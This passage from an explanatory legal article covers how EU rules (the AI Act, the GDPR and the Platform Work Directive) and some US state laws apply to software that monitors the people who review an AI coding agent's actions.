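3. No exemption must apply. Article 6(3) of the 2024 Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, including certain tools for detecting departures from earlier decision-making patterns. That could describe software that notices when reviews get shorter. But the exemption never covers profiling, and the GDPR's definition of profiling includes automated evaluation of someone's performance at work, reliability or behaviour. An AI tool that scores individual overseers would therefore lose the exemption.
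4. Someone must take on the resulting duties. If the shop builds the tool for its own use under its own name, it is both provider and deployer. It then has to manage the risks, document the system, provide for logging and assign people to oversee it. It also has to inform the affected workers and their representatives before using it.

On this reading, most AI tools that score individual overseers will be high-risk from 2 December 2027. No court has been able to test this reading yet, because the rules don't apply until then.

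The software that checks whether the developer is paying attention is high-risk, which makes sense because a wrong verdict could lead to someone losing a promotion or a job. The coding agent is not high-risk, even though it can destroy the address table. Article 14 also requires human oversight of the monitoring tool, and those overseers could fall into the habit of accepting its verdicts, as the developer did with the agent's output. The shop can avoid much of the burden by testing its prompts instead of its staff, or by limiting itself to simple counts, although the GDPR would still apply to any data about individuals.

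### Platform workers and the United States

The EU's Platform Work Directive bars digital labour platforms from using automated monitoring to process data about workers' emotional or psychological state. This is stricter than the AI Act, which has an exception for safety, but the directive covers only people who work through these platforms, such as delivery riders. It could apply to overseers whom a company hires through such a platform to review an agent's actions.

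The directive also requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years, how their automated decisions affect workers. The staff who do this must have the authority to override those decisions, and platforms may not punish them for using it. That protection would help any overseer who has to choose between stopping an agent and meeting a deadline. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and overseers' rights in practice depend on how each country does so.

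The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR or the AI Act. Federal law mostly lets employers monitor work on their own systems, but some states add limits. New York requires employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring. Illinois requires private companies to get written consent before collecting certain biometric identifiers, including scans of face geometry, and this requirement could apply to some camera-based gaze tracking.

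California's privacy law covers employees, and its new rules on automated decisions come closest to the UK's approach. From January 2027, companies must comply with these rules if they use automated technology to make significant decisions about people, such as whom to hire. Human involvement counts under the rules only if the person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A company that relies on human review to fall outside the rules would therefore have a good reason to keep evidence of how its reviewers work.
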